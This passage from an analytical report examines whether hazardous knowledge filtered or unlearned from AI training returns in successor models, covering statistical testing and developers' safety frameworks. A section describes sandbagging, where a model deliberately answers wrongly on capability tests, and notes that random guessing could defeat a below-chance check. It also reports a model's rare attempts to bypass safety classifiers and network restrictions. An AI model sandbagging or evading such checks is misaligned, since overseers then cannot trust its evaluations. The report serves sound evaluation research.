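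Wallace and colleagues also did not train gpt-oss on the documents the filter had removed, and they acknowledge that doing so might have improved the model further. Their "worst case" therefore leaves out an attacker who collects the missing text.

Testers cannot prove that no better elicitation method exists, but they can become more confident when several different methods stop producing gains. In biology, letting many copies of the model vote on an answer did not help, and on cyber tasks, none of the additional methods added more than four points. But the training data was small, and the tools were fairly simple.

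When testers compare versions of a model, putting equal effort into drawing out each version's knowledge matters as much as putting in maximum effort. Wallace and colleagues did not give the competing open models the same special training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do. A developer makes the same mistake if it tests a new model with new elicitation tools and compares the result with the previous model's original score.

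### Sandbagging and awareness of being tested

Even good tools and prompts may not reveal what a model can do if it sandbags, meaning that it answers wrongly on purpose. The model would need some way to recognise a test, which is easy when the test is a list of multiple-choice questions about weapons. Recognising a test is not itself sandbagging, since a model can do so and still answer as well as it can.

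Anthropic considers possible sandbagging on dangerous-capability tests when judging how reliable its own assessment is. For Opus 5, it reports that monitoring of the model's use inside the company "surfaced no instances of sandbagging". The same monitoring caught occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and a few to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it covered, so it can detect some rare misbehaviour. But sandbagging can be harder to detect than an attempt to get past a network restriction, which leaves a visible trace, because a deliberate wrong answer can look like an ordinary mistake. Staff also probably ask few questions about weapons in their daily work, so the model would have few chances to sandbag on a removed domain.

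Anthropic rates the alignment risk from Opus 5 as very low and writes that the model's observed covert capabilities do not reduce its confidence relative to earlier models. This overall judgement does not guarantee that any particular low score reflects what the model actually knows.

Testers can look for scores below what guessing would produce. A model that guesses on 868 four-option questions should score about 25%, with a standard error of 1.5 points. A score below 21% would be very unlikely by chance and would suggest that the model can identify correct answers and is avoiding them. A model hiding its knowledge more carefully could escape this check by guessing at random.

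Training a model on part of the removed domain may expose knowledge it is hiding. If rewarding correct answers on some questions also suddenly improves its answers to independent questions, the model probably already had the knowledge. Deeb and Roger designed this test for unlearning, so using it to detect sandbagging goes beyond its original purpose, and a model that sandbagged selectively might still pass.

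| Cause of the low score | Typical sign | Check | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Low scores with every method, including after training on related facts | Compare with a filtered predecessor and an unfiltered twin | A better method might still recover something |
| Refusal | The model declines or gives empty answers | Test a helpful-only version and report its refusal rate | Some refusals may remain, and the extra training may change other abilities |
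| Masking by unlearning | Independent facts return after brief retraining | Relearning test, probes of internal states and attacks with prompts | Facts hidden separately may not return, and a probe may learn from its own training data |
| Weak elicitation | Scores rise with tools, better prompts or more attempts | Give both models the same tools and the same extra training | Nobody can prove that the elicitation was the best possible |
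| Sandbagging | Scores below chance, or a sudden drop between snapshots | Monitor the model, compare snapshots and train on part of the subject | A model that guesses at random can look ignorant |

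## When does a higher score mean that removed knowledge has returned?

After testers have dealt with refusals, weak elicitation and the other causes of a misleadingly low score, the successor may still score higher than its predecessor on the removed domain. The rise could be due to chance, or the new model could be better at answering questions on almost any subject. Testers have to show that both explanations are unlikely before treating the rise as evidence that removed knowledge has returned.

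### Is the rise larger than chance would produce?

Any test uses only a sample of the questions its writers could have asked, and a different sample would have given a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how to calculate the size of this error when two models answer the same questions. For each question i, testers subtract the predecessor's score from the successor's. The result, d_i, is 1 if only the successor answered correctly, −1 if only the predecessor did, and 0 otherwise. The average of these differences, D, is the rise in the score, and its standard error is

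SE = √[ Σ(d_i − D)² / (n(n − 1)) ]

where n is the number of questions. If the models are equally good, D will lie more than 1.96 standard errors from zero only about 5% of the time. Testers usually call a difference that large significant.

Suppose both models answer the same 1,000 questions, and the predecessor gets 360 right and the successor 400. Only the successor is right on 150 questions, and only the predecessor is right on 110. The rise is 4 points with a standard error of 1.6 points, so it is significant. A tester who knew only the two totals would have to treat the scores as independent. The standard error would then be 2.2 points, and the same rise would not be significant. Pairing the answers lowers the standard error because the same questions tend to be hard for different models.

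The formula assumes that the questions are independent. Miller found that on a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times what the simple formula gave. Tests of removed knowledge may have the same problem if their writers took several questions from one scientific paper. If the filter misses that paper, the model may improve on all the questions drawn from it, so ten such questions are closer to one observation than to ten. Testers should record the source of each question so that they can correct the standard error and notice when a higher score comes from a single paper.

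### How many questions does a test need?

Miller also gives a formula for planning a test. For a false-alarm rate of 5% and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ, testers need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

questions, where V is the variance of d_i, a measure of how widely the differences between the two models' answers vary.

Chen and colleagues reported scores of 33.7% without filtering and 30.8% with it, so δ = 0.029. If the two models' answers were unrelated, V would be 0.337 × 0.663 + 0.308 × 0.692, or about 0.437, and each model would have to answer about 4,100 questions to detect this difference. If the answers had a correlation of 0.5, V would halve and about 2,000 questions would be enough.

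The lower figure is probably realistic for most pairs of models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared the answers of many pairs of models and found that V is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is one model's accuracy. This is about half its value for uncorrelated answers. But the paper studied tests of general ability, mostly in mathematics and programming. A developer with an effective filter may need the full 4,100, because two filtered models that guess independently have uncorrelated answers.

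WMDP has too few questions to detect small differences in score reliably. The first version, according to Li and colleagues, had 1,520 questions on biology, 2,225 on cyber and 412 on chemistry. The later version is smaller, and EleutherAI used 1,273 biology questions. With that many questions and a correlation of 0.5, the smallest difference testers could detect reliably is about 3.7 points, which is more than the entire effect of Anthropic's filter. With 412 chemistry questions, it is about 6.5 points.

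Chen and colleagues attached a margin of only 0.4 points to each score, but if each model had answered WMDP's roughly 1,700 biology and chemistry questions once, the standard error of each score would be about 1.1 points. They do not explain how they calculated the margin, which may measure how much a score varies when a model answers the same questions again. The drop in score is plausible, because other filtering experiments found larger ones, but a margin that measures only this variation would not show that the drop would also appear on different questions.

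Wang separates data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. Testers can reduce prediction noise by asking each question several times and averaging the results. In Miller's example of a test with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. On multiple-choice questions, testers can skip the repetition and score the probability the model assigns to the correct option. This would suit filtered models well, since that probability may rise slightly before the model starts choosing the right answer.

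Testers can also average over snapshots. Wang uses 500 programming tasks to compare two training runs that began from the same model. With one snapshot each, the difference was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging five consecutive snapshots increased it to 3.5.

If a developer trained the same successor again with different random starting values, its score would change somewhat. A standard error calculated from the questions does not include this variation, and collecting more questions and answers does not reduce it. Such a standard error can support the claim that this successor scores higher than this predecessor. To claim that the new data caused the rise, the developer would also need to know how much scores vary between otherwise identical training runs, and developers can afford to measure that only with small models.

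The usual formulas also fail on very short tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that they usually understate the uncertainty dramatically on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. When a model fails all 30 tasks in a test, for example, the formula gives a standard error of zero, although a model that succeeds 9% of the time would fail all 30 in about one test out of seventeen. Many tests of long tasks are this short.

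### Why "no significant difference" is not "no difference"

Suppose a predecessor scores 30% on 412 chemistry questions and its successor scores 34%. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the rise is 2.3 points, so the difference is not significant. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.5 to 8.5 points, so there could be no change or a rise almost three times as large as the effect of Anthropic's filter. A short test makes a non-significant result more likely, which gives a developer that hopes to find no difference an incentive to use one.

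An equivalence test assumes that the knowledge has returned to an important degree unless the data show otherwise. Testers first choose a margin, the largest rise in score that they would consider unimportant. They reject the assumption only if D + 1.645 × SE is below that margin. A two-sided version also rules out a large fall.

Maiwald and colleagues used the two-sided version to check that their filters had not harmed protein models' predictions for non-viral proteins. They measured the change in nats, the unit of prediction loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Across 3,000 sequences the change was at most 0.008 nats, and they could rule out a change of more than 0.02. The 0.02 margin was small enough to be informative, because filtering had worsened predictions for viral proteins by 0.102 to 0.161 nats in their 650-million-parameter models.

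A check for returned knowledge needs a margin well below the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models. Anthropic's gap was 2.9 points, so a margin of 3 points would let a model pass even if it had regained everything the filter removed. Half the gap would be a more sensible margin, but an 80% chance of showing equivalence would then require about 6,300 questions, even if the models' answers had a correlation of 0.5. EleutherAI's gap was around 10 points on its questions without visible options. With a margin of half that gap, about 930 questions are enough even if the models' answers are unrelated, and the test has 1,076. A developer can therefore verify an effective filter with existing questions much more easily than a weak one.

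Testers have to fix the margin before they see the successor's score. Otherwise they can always choose one that the model passes.

### An unchanged average can hide changed answers

A successor may also learn some removed facts while its average stays level, if it gets other questions wrong that its predecessor got right. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, measured such flips on a harmless task. They asked successive versions of several models to grade how relevant a passage was to a search query, and kept the instructions the same. When they moved from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 under the simpler of two prompts, about 15% more of the grades matched those of human graders. This gain combined 21.8% of cases that went from wrong to right with 6.7% that went from right to wrong. (The paper sometimes describes these figures as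 shares of the correct grades, but they fit its averages only as shares of all cases.)

Some answers flip between right and wrong even when nobody has changed the model, so testers should run the predecessor twice and count the flips between the two runs. Yu and colleagues repeated one set of tests three times and found that the average varied by less than 0.1 points. Many individual answers could still have flipped, because flips in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

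For removed knowledge, it matters most whether the gains are concentrated in one topic. In the first version of WMDP, one biology topic accounted for 152 of the 1,520 questions. Suppose a successor rises from 30% to 50% on this topic and stays level on the rest. Its score on the topic rises by about five standard errors, but its overall score rises by only 2 points, or about 1.7 standard errors, which is not significant.

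Looking at every topic separately creates false alarms, however. That version of WMDP divided its questions into 22 topics. If nothing has changed and the topics are independent, the chance that at least one shows a significant difference is

1 − 0.95²² ≈ 68%

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of topics. With 22 topics, a difference then has to exceed about 3.05 standard errors instead of 1.96, and testers need almost twice as many questions per topic to detect it. The rise of five standard errors in the example would still count. However, the smallest topic had only 15 questions, which is enough to detect only a very large change. Testers can also use half of the questions to find suspicious topics and the other half to check them.

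### Subtracting general improvement

A significant rise on the removed domain may still come from general improvement. Testers can estimate how much of it does by testing a control domain at the same time. The difference in differences is

DiD = (R_successor − R_predecessor) − (C_successor − C_predecessor)

where R is the score on the removed domain and C the score on the control domain. If a successor rises from 26% to 40% on the removed domain and from 50% to 61% on the control domain, the DiD is 14 − 11 = 3 points. General improvement would then account for most of the rise. The subtraction also adds the uncertainty of the control score. If each rise has a standard error of 1.5 points and the two are independent, the DiD has one of 2.1, so 3 points would not be significant.

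The calculation assumes that scores in both domains would have risen by the same amount if no knowledge had returned. Maiwald and colleagues' protein experiment shows that this assumption can be badly wrong. As the models trained without viral proteins grew, their score on viral mutations still rose by 0.071, so a rise alone does not show that a filter leaked.

On non-viral proteins the same models gained 0.231, which gives a DiD of −0.160. The DiD for the unfiltered models was only −0.036. A working filter produced a strongly negative value because general improvement carried over only partly to the removed domain. If a leak had restored half of the viral improvement that the largest filtered model lost to filtering, its DiD would still be about −0.10, and a tester looking for a positive value would miss the leak. The right comparison is with the DiD that a working filter would produce,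 which testers can estimate only from earlier models or from an unfiltered twin.

Scores also compress ability near the bottom and top of a test. The formula that Jin and colleagues use for four-option questions shows the effect. Suppose a model's underlying ability improves by one unit in both domains, and the removed domain starts at 28.6%, just above chance. The DiD then depends on where the control score starts:

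| Starting score on the control domain | Rise on the removed domain | Rise on the control domain | DiD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28.6% | 5.4 points | 5.4 points | 0 |
| 62.5% | 5.4 points | 17.3 points | −11.9 |
| 96.4% | 5.4 points | 2.2 points | +3.2 |

The improvement is the same in every row, but subtracting the scores could hide a substantial leak when the control test is of medium difficulty, and raises a false alarm when it is easy. Converting the scores to abilities before subtracting them avoids this distortion. But near chance, a small error in the score becomes a large error in the ability. A model that scores 27.0% instead of 28.6%, which could easily happen by luck, would appear to be 0.6 units less able.

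The control domain can mislead for reasons other than its difficulty. If the developer added a lot of ordinary chemistry to the successor's training data, a chemistry control will rise more than general ability did, and subtracting it could cancel out a real return. If the old filter removed too much and the developer has corrected it, the control domain will recover along with the removed one. Testers can guard against both problems by using several control domains at different distances from the removed one, such as college biology, chemistry and history. If the DiDs differ widely, testers should not rely on any one of them.

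### Comparing the successor with an unfiltered twin

The most direct comparison is with an unfiltered twin of the successor, and training one is affordable for a small research model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that training takes about six operations per parameter per token. For each of EleutherAI's models, with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion training tokens, that gives 2.3 × 10²² operations. At the chip speed and price Maiwald and colleagues assume, one twin would take about 19,000 chip-hours and cost about $75,000. At the same hourly price, duplicating a commercial model that trains on 10,000 chips for a month would cost around $29 million. The developer would also have to guard the twin, because it would contain the knowledge the filter was meant to keep out.

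Twins have to differ only in the removed text, which is hard to achieve. EleutherAI had less text left after filtering, so it trained the filtered models on some documents more than once to reach 550 billion tokens. In one version, it also replaced the documents discarded from the last stage of training with others that its classifier had approved, to keep the share of scientific text similar. The replacement is sensible because a model trained on less science would be worse at biology for reasons unrelated to hazardous knowledge. But the comparison then measures the combined effect of removing some documents and adding others.

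The gap between a filtered model and its twin can shrink even without a leak. When Maiwald and colleagues added extra training on non-viral proteins, the gap on viral mutations narrowed from about 0.12 to 0.09, presumably because related data helps a model more when it lacks the direct source. A developer that adds such data to a successor should therefore expect some narrowing.

Developers that cannot afford a full twin can train small pairs and extrapolate. Training two models, each with a tenth of the successor's parameters and a tenth of its data, costs about 2% as much as training the successor. But the effect may not appear at small sizes. In the protein experiment, filtering significantly reduced the mutation score only at 650 million and 3 billion parameters. Someone who had stopped at 150 million would have found no clear effect and might have predicted none for the larger models.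 The prediction loss showed a significant effect at every size, so it is a better basis for extrapolation than a test score that stays near its floor.

A developer could also use small models to test a narrower question, which may be more useful: whether the successor's training data contains more of the removed domain. The developer would train two models of the same size with the same recipe, one on the predecessor's filtered data and one on the successor's. If the second has a lower loss on held-out hazardous papers but not on harmless papers in the same style, the new data probably does contain more of the domain. General improvement is a much less likely explanation because the size and recipe are the same. The comparison would miss anything that enters during post-training, unless the developer repeats that stage too.

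### Finding when and where the knowledge entered

Snapshots can help locate the data responsible for a rise. If the score on the removed domain jumps between two snapshots while the control score rises smoothly, the text the model processed between them probably caused the jump. EleutherAI trained its models in two stages, first on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens with more instructional and specialised material. Testing a model at the end of each stage would show which stage added the knowledge.

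This works best when the hazardous text entered all at once, for example in a new dataset for the final stage. Developers usually shuffle web text before training, so documents that a filter missed are spread over the whole run and raise the score gradually. The score can also jump without hazardous knowledge returning, because a model may learn to answer questions in the test's format during a late stage. And a developer that compares twenty pairs of neighbouring snapshots will probably find a significant jump by chance, as with the 22 topics.

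The developer can check a suspicious stage by returning to the last snapshot before the jump and repeating the training without the suspect data. For a model trained like EleutherAI's, repeating the final stage would take 9% of the compute of a full twin. If the jump disappears and the control score does not change, the suspect data very likely caused the jump. This test gives the strongest evidence of cause a developer can get without training a new model from scratch.

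Marker facts show more directly where a higher score comes from. These are facts that appear only in the removed documents and can't be worked out from other knowledge, such as the number of samples in a particular study. Deeb and Roger used such facts to test unlearning, and testers could adapt the idea to compare models by offering each true value alongside an equally plausible false one. On 200 such pairs, a model without the knowledge should get about 100 right, with a standard error of 7. If the predecessor gets 101 right and the successor 130, better reasoning is an unlikely explanation, because reasoning can't identify the true values. The facts can be harmless in themselves, so the test need not contain dangerous information.

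Testers would have to check that each fact appears only in the removed documents. If a review article or press release repeats it, the model could have learned it from text the developer meant to keep. Publication dates can narrow the source further. If the successor knows only markers from papers newer than its predecessor's training data, the filter probably failed on new text. If it also knows older ones, the developer has more reason to suspect a relaxed filter or a newly acquired archive.

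A low score on the markers is much weaker evidence, because models often fail to learn a detail they have seen only once. Testing an unfiltered model trained on the documents, even a small one, shows how serious this problem is. If that model gets only 110 of the 200 pairs right, the test could hardly detect a leak, and the markers need replacing. A successor can also learn the substance of a hazardous paper from a summary that omits incidental details, so it could have the knowledge and still have to guess on every marker.

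## When must developers repeat the tests, and against which model?

Running every available test on every new model would be slow and expensive, so developers need rules for when to test and how thoroughly. They mostly write these rules themselves, in their safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI. Not every framework covers the timing of tests. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview by METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists nine policies with rules on how often to test. The policies of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA are not on that list.

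### What triggers a new round of tests

Anthropic's first policy required it to reassess its models after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after three months. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as extra computing, so a developer that doubled both its computing and its efficiency would reach the fourfold mark. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the three-month interval to six months' worth of improvements made after pretraining, because the shorter interval had led its teams to test often rather than thoroughly.

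On its page about the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it once completed its tests three days late and that some lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step. It says the delay let its teams improve their elicitation. Rushed tests are a particular problem when developers check for removed knowledge, because weak elicitation and missing knowledge both produce low scores.

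Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.4, in effect since July, contains neither of the old triggers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models and some that it uses only internally. A new model does not automatically lead to a new report.

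Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it deploys a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed. It must do the same within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or from automating research. The policy does not define "significantly" with a number, so Anthropic can consider abilities that a compute figure would miss, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the company has skipped a required analysis.

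Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment of a new model's dangerous capabilities before its first release outside the company. The company can make an exception for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. The framework treats two versions as the same model if their basic capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run.

For later versions of the same model, Google DeepMind first compares the new version with the last one that went through a full assessment, looking at features such as origin, size and scores on general benchmarks. Another full assessment is necessary only if the new version is materially more capable and the gain could undermine the company's reasons for accepting the risk.

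A successor trained from scratch therefore gets the full assessment. This is sensible because the developer has had to repeat the removal. But further training can also bring back knowledge that unlearning had suppressed, and a version produced that way first goes through the simpler check. General benchmarks could easily miss the returned knowledge, just as the overall MMLU score barely reflected the loss of virology knowledge in the experiment by Li and colleagues. Google DeepMind may add light versions of its dangerous-capability tests at this stage, which would be more likely to detect the problem, but the framework does not require this.

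The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers every frontier model the company plans to release externally. It also covers smaller updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability, and major changes in how OpenAI makes a model available, such as publishing its weights. Covering these changes is useful for removed knowledge because publishing the weights lets anyone try to train the knowledge back in, even though the model itself has not changed.

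Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting this framework after an unreleased model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, cited early evidence that Astra, another model then in development, might have reached OpenAI's highest cyber threshold. It also described work on stronger safeguards at every stage of training, which suggests that tests just before release may no longer be early enough.

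### What developers compare the new model with

All three companies judge a model by whether it has reached a fixed level of dangerous ability, but Anthropic and Google DeepMind first compare it with earlier models to decide whether they need to examine it closely.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Every three to six months, or sooner for a significantly more capable model | First external release of a new model, or a material gain in a later version | A new frontier model, an unexpectedly large gain, or a major change in availability |
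| Tests | No fixed list, but evidence and an argument for each threat | Dangerous-capability tests in each risk area, with lighter versions for updates | Automated tests, with closer study where necessary |
| Model used to decide whether to test | All models whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed | The last version that had a full assessment | Earlier models, when judging whether an update brings a large gain |
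| Standard for the outcome | Fixed thresholds | Fixed thresholds | Fixed "High" and "Critical" thresholds |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An "appropriate governance function" | Company leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |

The thresholds describe what someone could do with the model rather than a test score. Anthropic's lower weapons threshold, for instance, concerns models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Google DeepMind's main threshold in this area concerns help for attackers with low to medium resources. The removed knowledge can return without bringing a model to either threshold, because it may be only part of what an attacker would need.

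Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattack. Its four thresholds cover two levels of chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic tried to limit cyber skills in Claude Opus 4.7 and did not specifically train for them in Claude Opus 5. If a later model in that line regained those skills, that alone would not cross a threshold in the policy. Google DeepMind and OpenAI do have cyber thresholds.

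Google DeepMind has two kinds of earlier warning. An alert threshold, set slightly below the main one, flags a model that could reach the main threshold before the next full assessment. In April 2026, the company also added a lower capability level for weapons, covering harm that would be significant but not severe. Removed knowledge that returned would be more likely to show up at these lower levels. But if the company concludes that a flagged model is still far from the main threshold and that the risks remain acceptable, it may raise the alert threshold, so that later models trigger an alert only when they are closer to the main threshold.

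The choice of reference model can determine whether a developer notices that removed knowledge has returned. Suppose a filtered model scores 30% on the removed domain, its successor scores 60%, and the developer's strongest model, which was never filtered, scores 70%. The successor's score is double its predecessor's, and most of the removed knowledge may well have returned. But a developer that compares the successor only with the strongest model will see a score 10 points lower and find nothing new to examine.

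A developer that compares each model with its strongest one is testing whether its products have become more dangerous overall. That is reasonable for a safety framework, but it reveals little about the filter. The more capable the unfiltered reference model is, the more knowledge a filtered successor can regain without the comparison detecting it.

### Who decides that a model has changed enough?

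Before running a full set of tests, the developer has to estimate how capable the model is. If the developer underestimates the model, it may skip the tests that would have revealed the mistake. The people who make this estimate therefore have as much influence over the result as those who write the tests.

Anthropic's experts draft the Risk Report and collect internal comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate. They share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Both bodies must approve the report if a decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks.

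Anthropic must commission an outside review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. The trust can also request a review at other times. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were correct.

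Google DeepMind writes that an appropriate governance function makes its decisions, and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews, but its Frontier Safety Framework does not name the people or committees involved. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new capability levels but calls the governance section thin and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement.

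OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, oversees the framework and recommends safeguards. This makes clear who gives the advice, but the group's members work for the company that wants to release the model.

### What the law requires

GovAI describes these frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices match California's law and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Anthropic also uses separate documents to address any legal requirements that go beyond its policy.

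The EU code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most advanced models who sign its safety chapter commit to a full risk assessment before they put a new model on the European market. They also run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, for example after a certain amount of time or training compute. They must update their assessment if they later have reason to think their justification for accepting a risk no longer holds.

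The code reduces some of these duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer must already have assessed the reference model fully, or have released it before the code appeared, and must know enough about how it works. The new model must not create materially different ways of causing harm, and it must score no higher than the reference model on relevant light benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer must also not know of any difference in the new model's design, abilities or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk. A model that qualifies does not need tests by independent outside evaluators.

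These conditions are stricter than a general judgement that a model does not advance the frontier, because a higher score on just one relevant benchmark can disqualify the model. They could even reveal a failed filter if the developer used the filtered predecessor as the reference model, but the code does not require that choice. If the reference were a stronger, unfiltered model, a successor that had regained most of the removed knowledge could still meet the conditions.

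California's law relies more on disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one, it must also publish a report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risks. The law does not prescribe particular tests or a reference model, and the developer's framework has to explain when a modification counts as substantial. If the framework defines this vaguely, the developer's legal duty is unclear, although the developer can be penalised for breaking a clear commitment.

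New York's law does not take effect until January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's approach, requiring developers to publish frameworks and reports rather than run a fixed set of tests.

### How developers scale testing down

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 shows how the older, numerical triggers worked. Claude Opus 4 had been released less than three months earlier, after a comprehensive assessment. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, then in force, allowed the company to deploy a model that was far enough from the capability thresholds, or one that had passed them if stronger safeguards were in place. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.1 had reached neither the fourfold increase in effective compute nor six months of accumulated improvements. The policy therefore did not require further tests, but Anthropic voluntarily ran an abridged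 set of automated ones.

In July 2026, Anthropic decided which tests to run on Claude Opus 5 by comparing it with Mythos 5, which it had already assessed, rather than with Opus 4.8, the previous Opus model. It therefore ran only automated tests for chemical and biological risks, without expert red-teaming or human trials. This meant Opus 5 could be much more capable than Opus 4.8 without needing the most demanding tests.

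Developers have good reasons to limit repeat testing in this way. Experts in biological weapons are scarce, and a trial with human participants can take longer than the gap between two releases. Some automated tests, such as the Dyno ones, are also expensive. A developer that had to repeat every test for each small update would probably do many of them badly. Anthropic's experience with its three-month interval supports this. Testing less often can leave time for better elicitation, and a thorough test of one model may provide more information than hurried tests of four.

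If a developer has shown that it can release its strongest model safely, a weaker model with the same safeguards should also be safe. This reasoning requires the weaker model to be weaker in every dangerous subject, which a general capability score cannot establish. Anthropic's general index put Opus 5 and Mythos 5 almost level, even though Quartz reported a gap in their ability to build exploits. The index could also fail to show a dangerous subject in which the new model is stronger.

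A developer can use its assessment of its strongest model to justify a smaller set of tests for a successor only if the two models also have the same safeguards. If the developer has relaxed the safeguards for a filtered line of models and the filter then fails, the successor could be more useful to an attacker than the strongest model, even if it is less capable.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose a developer ignores any rise of less than 5 points on the removed domain, and each of four updates adds 3 points. The score goes from 30% to 42%, but the developer ignores every rise because each version is compared only with the one before it. If the developer had compared each version with the first model, the second update would have exceeded the limit, with a total rise of 6 points.

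Google DeepMind's rule partly guards against small gains accumulating over successive updates, because the company compares a new version with the last one that had a full assessment, however many updates came in between. Gains can still accumulate if the company never judges their total to be significant, or if they are too narrow to show up in general benchmarks.

Anthropic's rule is less clear on this point. The company compares a new model with all those whose risks it has analysed in public, including in a system card, but the policy does not specify how thorough that analysis has to be. If a short analysis based on automated tests is enough, a slightly stronger model can become the reference for the next one without having had a full assessment. After several rounds, the evidence from experts and human participants may describe a model much weaker than the current one.

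The regular Risk Reports limit how long this can go on, since Anthropic has to cover all its deployed models at least every six months. But it expects to analyse similar models together. The misalignment discussion in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a separate section for models other than Mythos 5 and an unnamed "Model 2". Grouping models avoids repetition, but for removed knowledge it works only if the models in a group went through the same removal, because two models of similar general ability can differ greatly in a subject that the developer filtered from only one of them.

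### Does anyone have to check an earlier removal?

None of these frameworks or laws specifically requires a developer to test whether hazardous knowledge removed earlier has returned. They focus mainly on whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, or has changed enough to need reassessment. A developer could therefore comply even if a new model regained everything that a filter removed from its predecessor, provided the new model stayed below the thresholds or had adequate safeguards.

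This is understandable in a framework for managing catastrophic risk. If a model cannot give an attacker serious help, it matters less whether the reason is a filter or the model's limited abilities. Google DeepMind applies this reasoning when it treats a model below all the company's capability levels as an acceptable risk for further development and release. But a developer that does not know which explanation is correct cannot predict what will happen when the next model is more capable. If the filter has stopped working, the margin below the threshold may disappear sooner than expected.

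Some existing rules could indirectly reveal a failed removal. When Anthropic describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it promises either to keep it in place or to track and report noteworthy changes. If the company listed its data filter there, it would have to disclose a decision to relax it. However, the policy calls for security, deployment and alignment safeguards, and does not mention filtering hazardous knowledge from the training data. The promise also concerns the company's practices, so Anthropic could run the same filter on new text and have no change to report even if the filter missed more hazardous material.

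Google DeepMind has a similar indirect rule. If it had accepted a model's risk because the model lacked certain knowledge, the return of that knowledge in a later version could undermine the justification and lead to a new full assessment, but only if the company noticed the return. The framework's examples of safeguards in use include safety training after pretraining, monitoring and user verification, but not data filtering. The company also suggests in the framework that developers review training data for signs of tampering.

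The EU code comes closest, because it counts filtering training data as a possible safeguard and requires developers to consider differences in safeguards before they treat a new model as similar to an old one. But developers only have to consider differences they know about, and they would not know that a filter had become less effective unless somebody had tested the new model on the removed domain.

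## What have repeated tests on successive models found?

No framework or law requires developers to check whether removed knowledge has returned, so most of the public evidence comes from tests they ran for other reasons. In the closest case, Anthropic tried to weaken the cyber skills of Claude Opus 4.7, one of a series of Opus models it released during 2026, and later ran several of the same cyber tests on that model's successors.

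### How much did Opus 4.7 lose?

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, as Bathgate reported in *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’*. The week before, it had announced that it would keep Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, in limited release and try new cyber safeguards on weaker models first. Opus 4.7 was the first of those weaker models. Anthropic mentions the attempt to reduce its cyber skills in one parenthesis of the release announcement, with no method, no estimate of the effect and no score for a version trained without the reduction. It says only that it "experimented" with reducing them, so it is unclear whether the attempt worked.

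Most of the tests from February are too easy for a useful comparison with the predecessor, Opus 4.6. It solved all 13 of the web-hacking challenges that Anthropic scored and 16 of 18 in cryptography, where one success in 30 attempts was enough. It also scored 100% on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, according to *Section 3*, a set of outside notes on the Mythos Preview system card. A model could lose a fair amount of skill and still score about as well on tests like these.

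CyberGym, a harder test, gives a model a short description of a known flaw in a real open-source program and asks it to reproduce the flaw. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 succeeded on 73.1% of the 1,507 tasks on the first try, and its chart at the release of Opus 4.7 listed 73.8% for Opus 4.6. With that many tasks, the 0.7-point difference has a standard error of between 1.1 and 1.6 points, depending on how closely the two models' answers agree, so the scores are effectively the same. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, also judged the two models similar in cyber capability.

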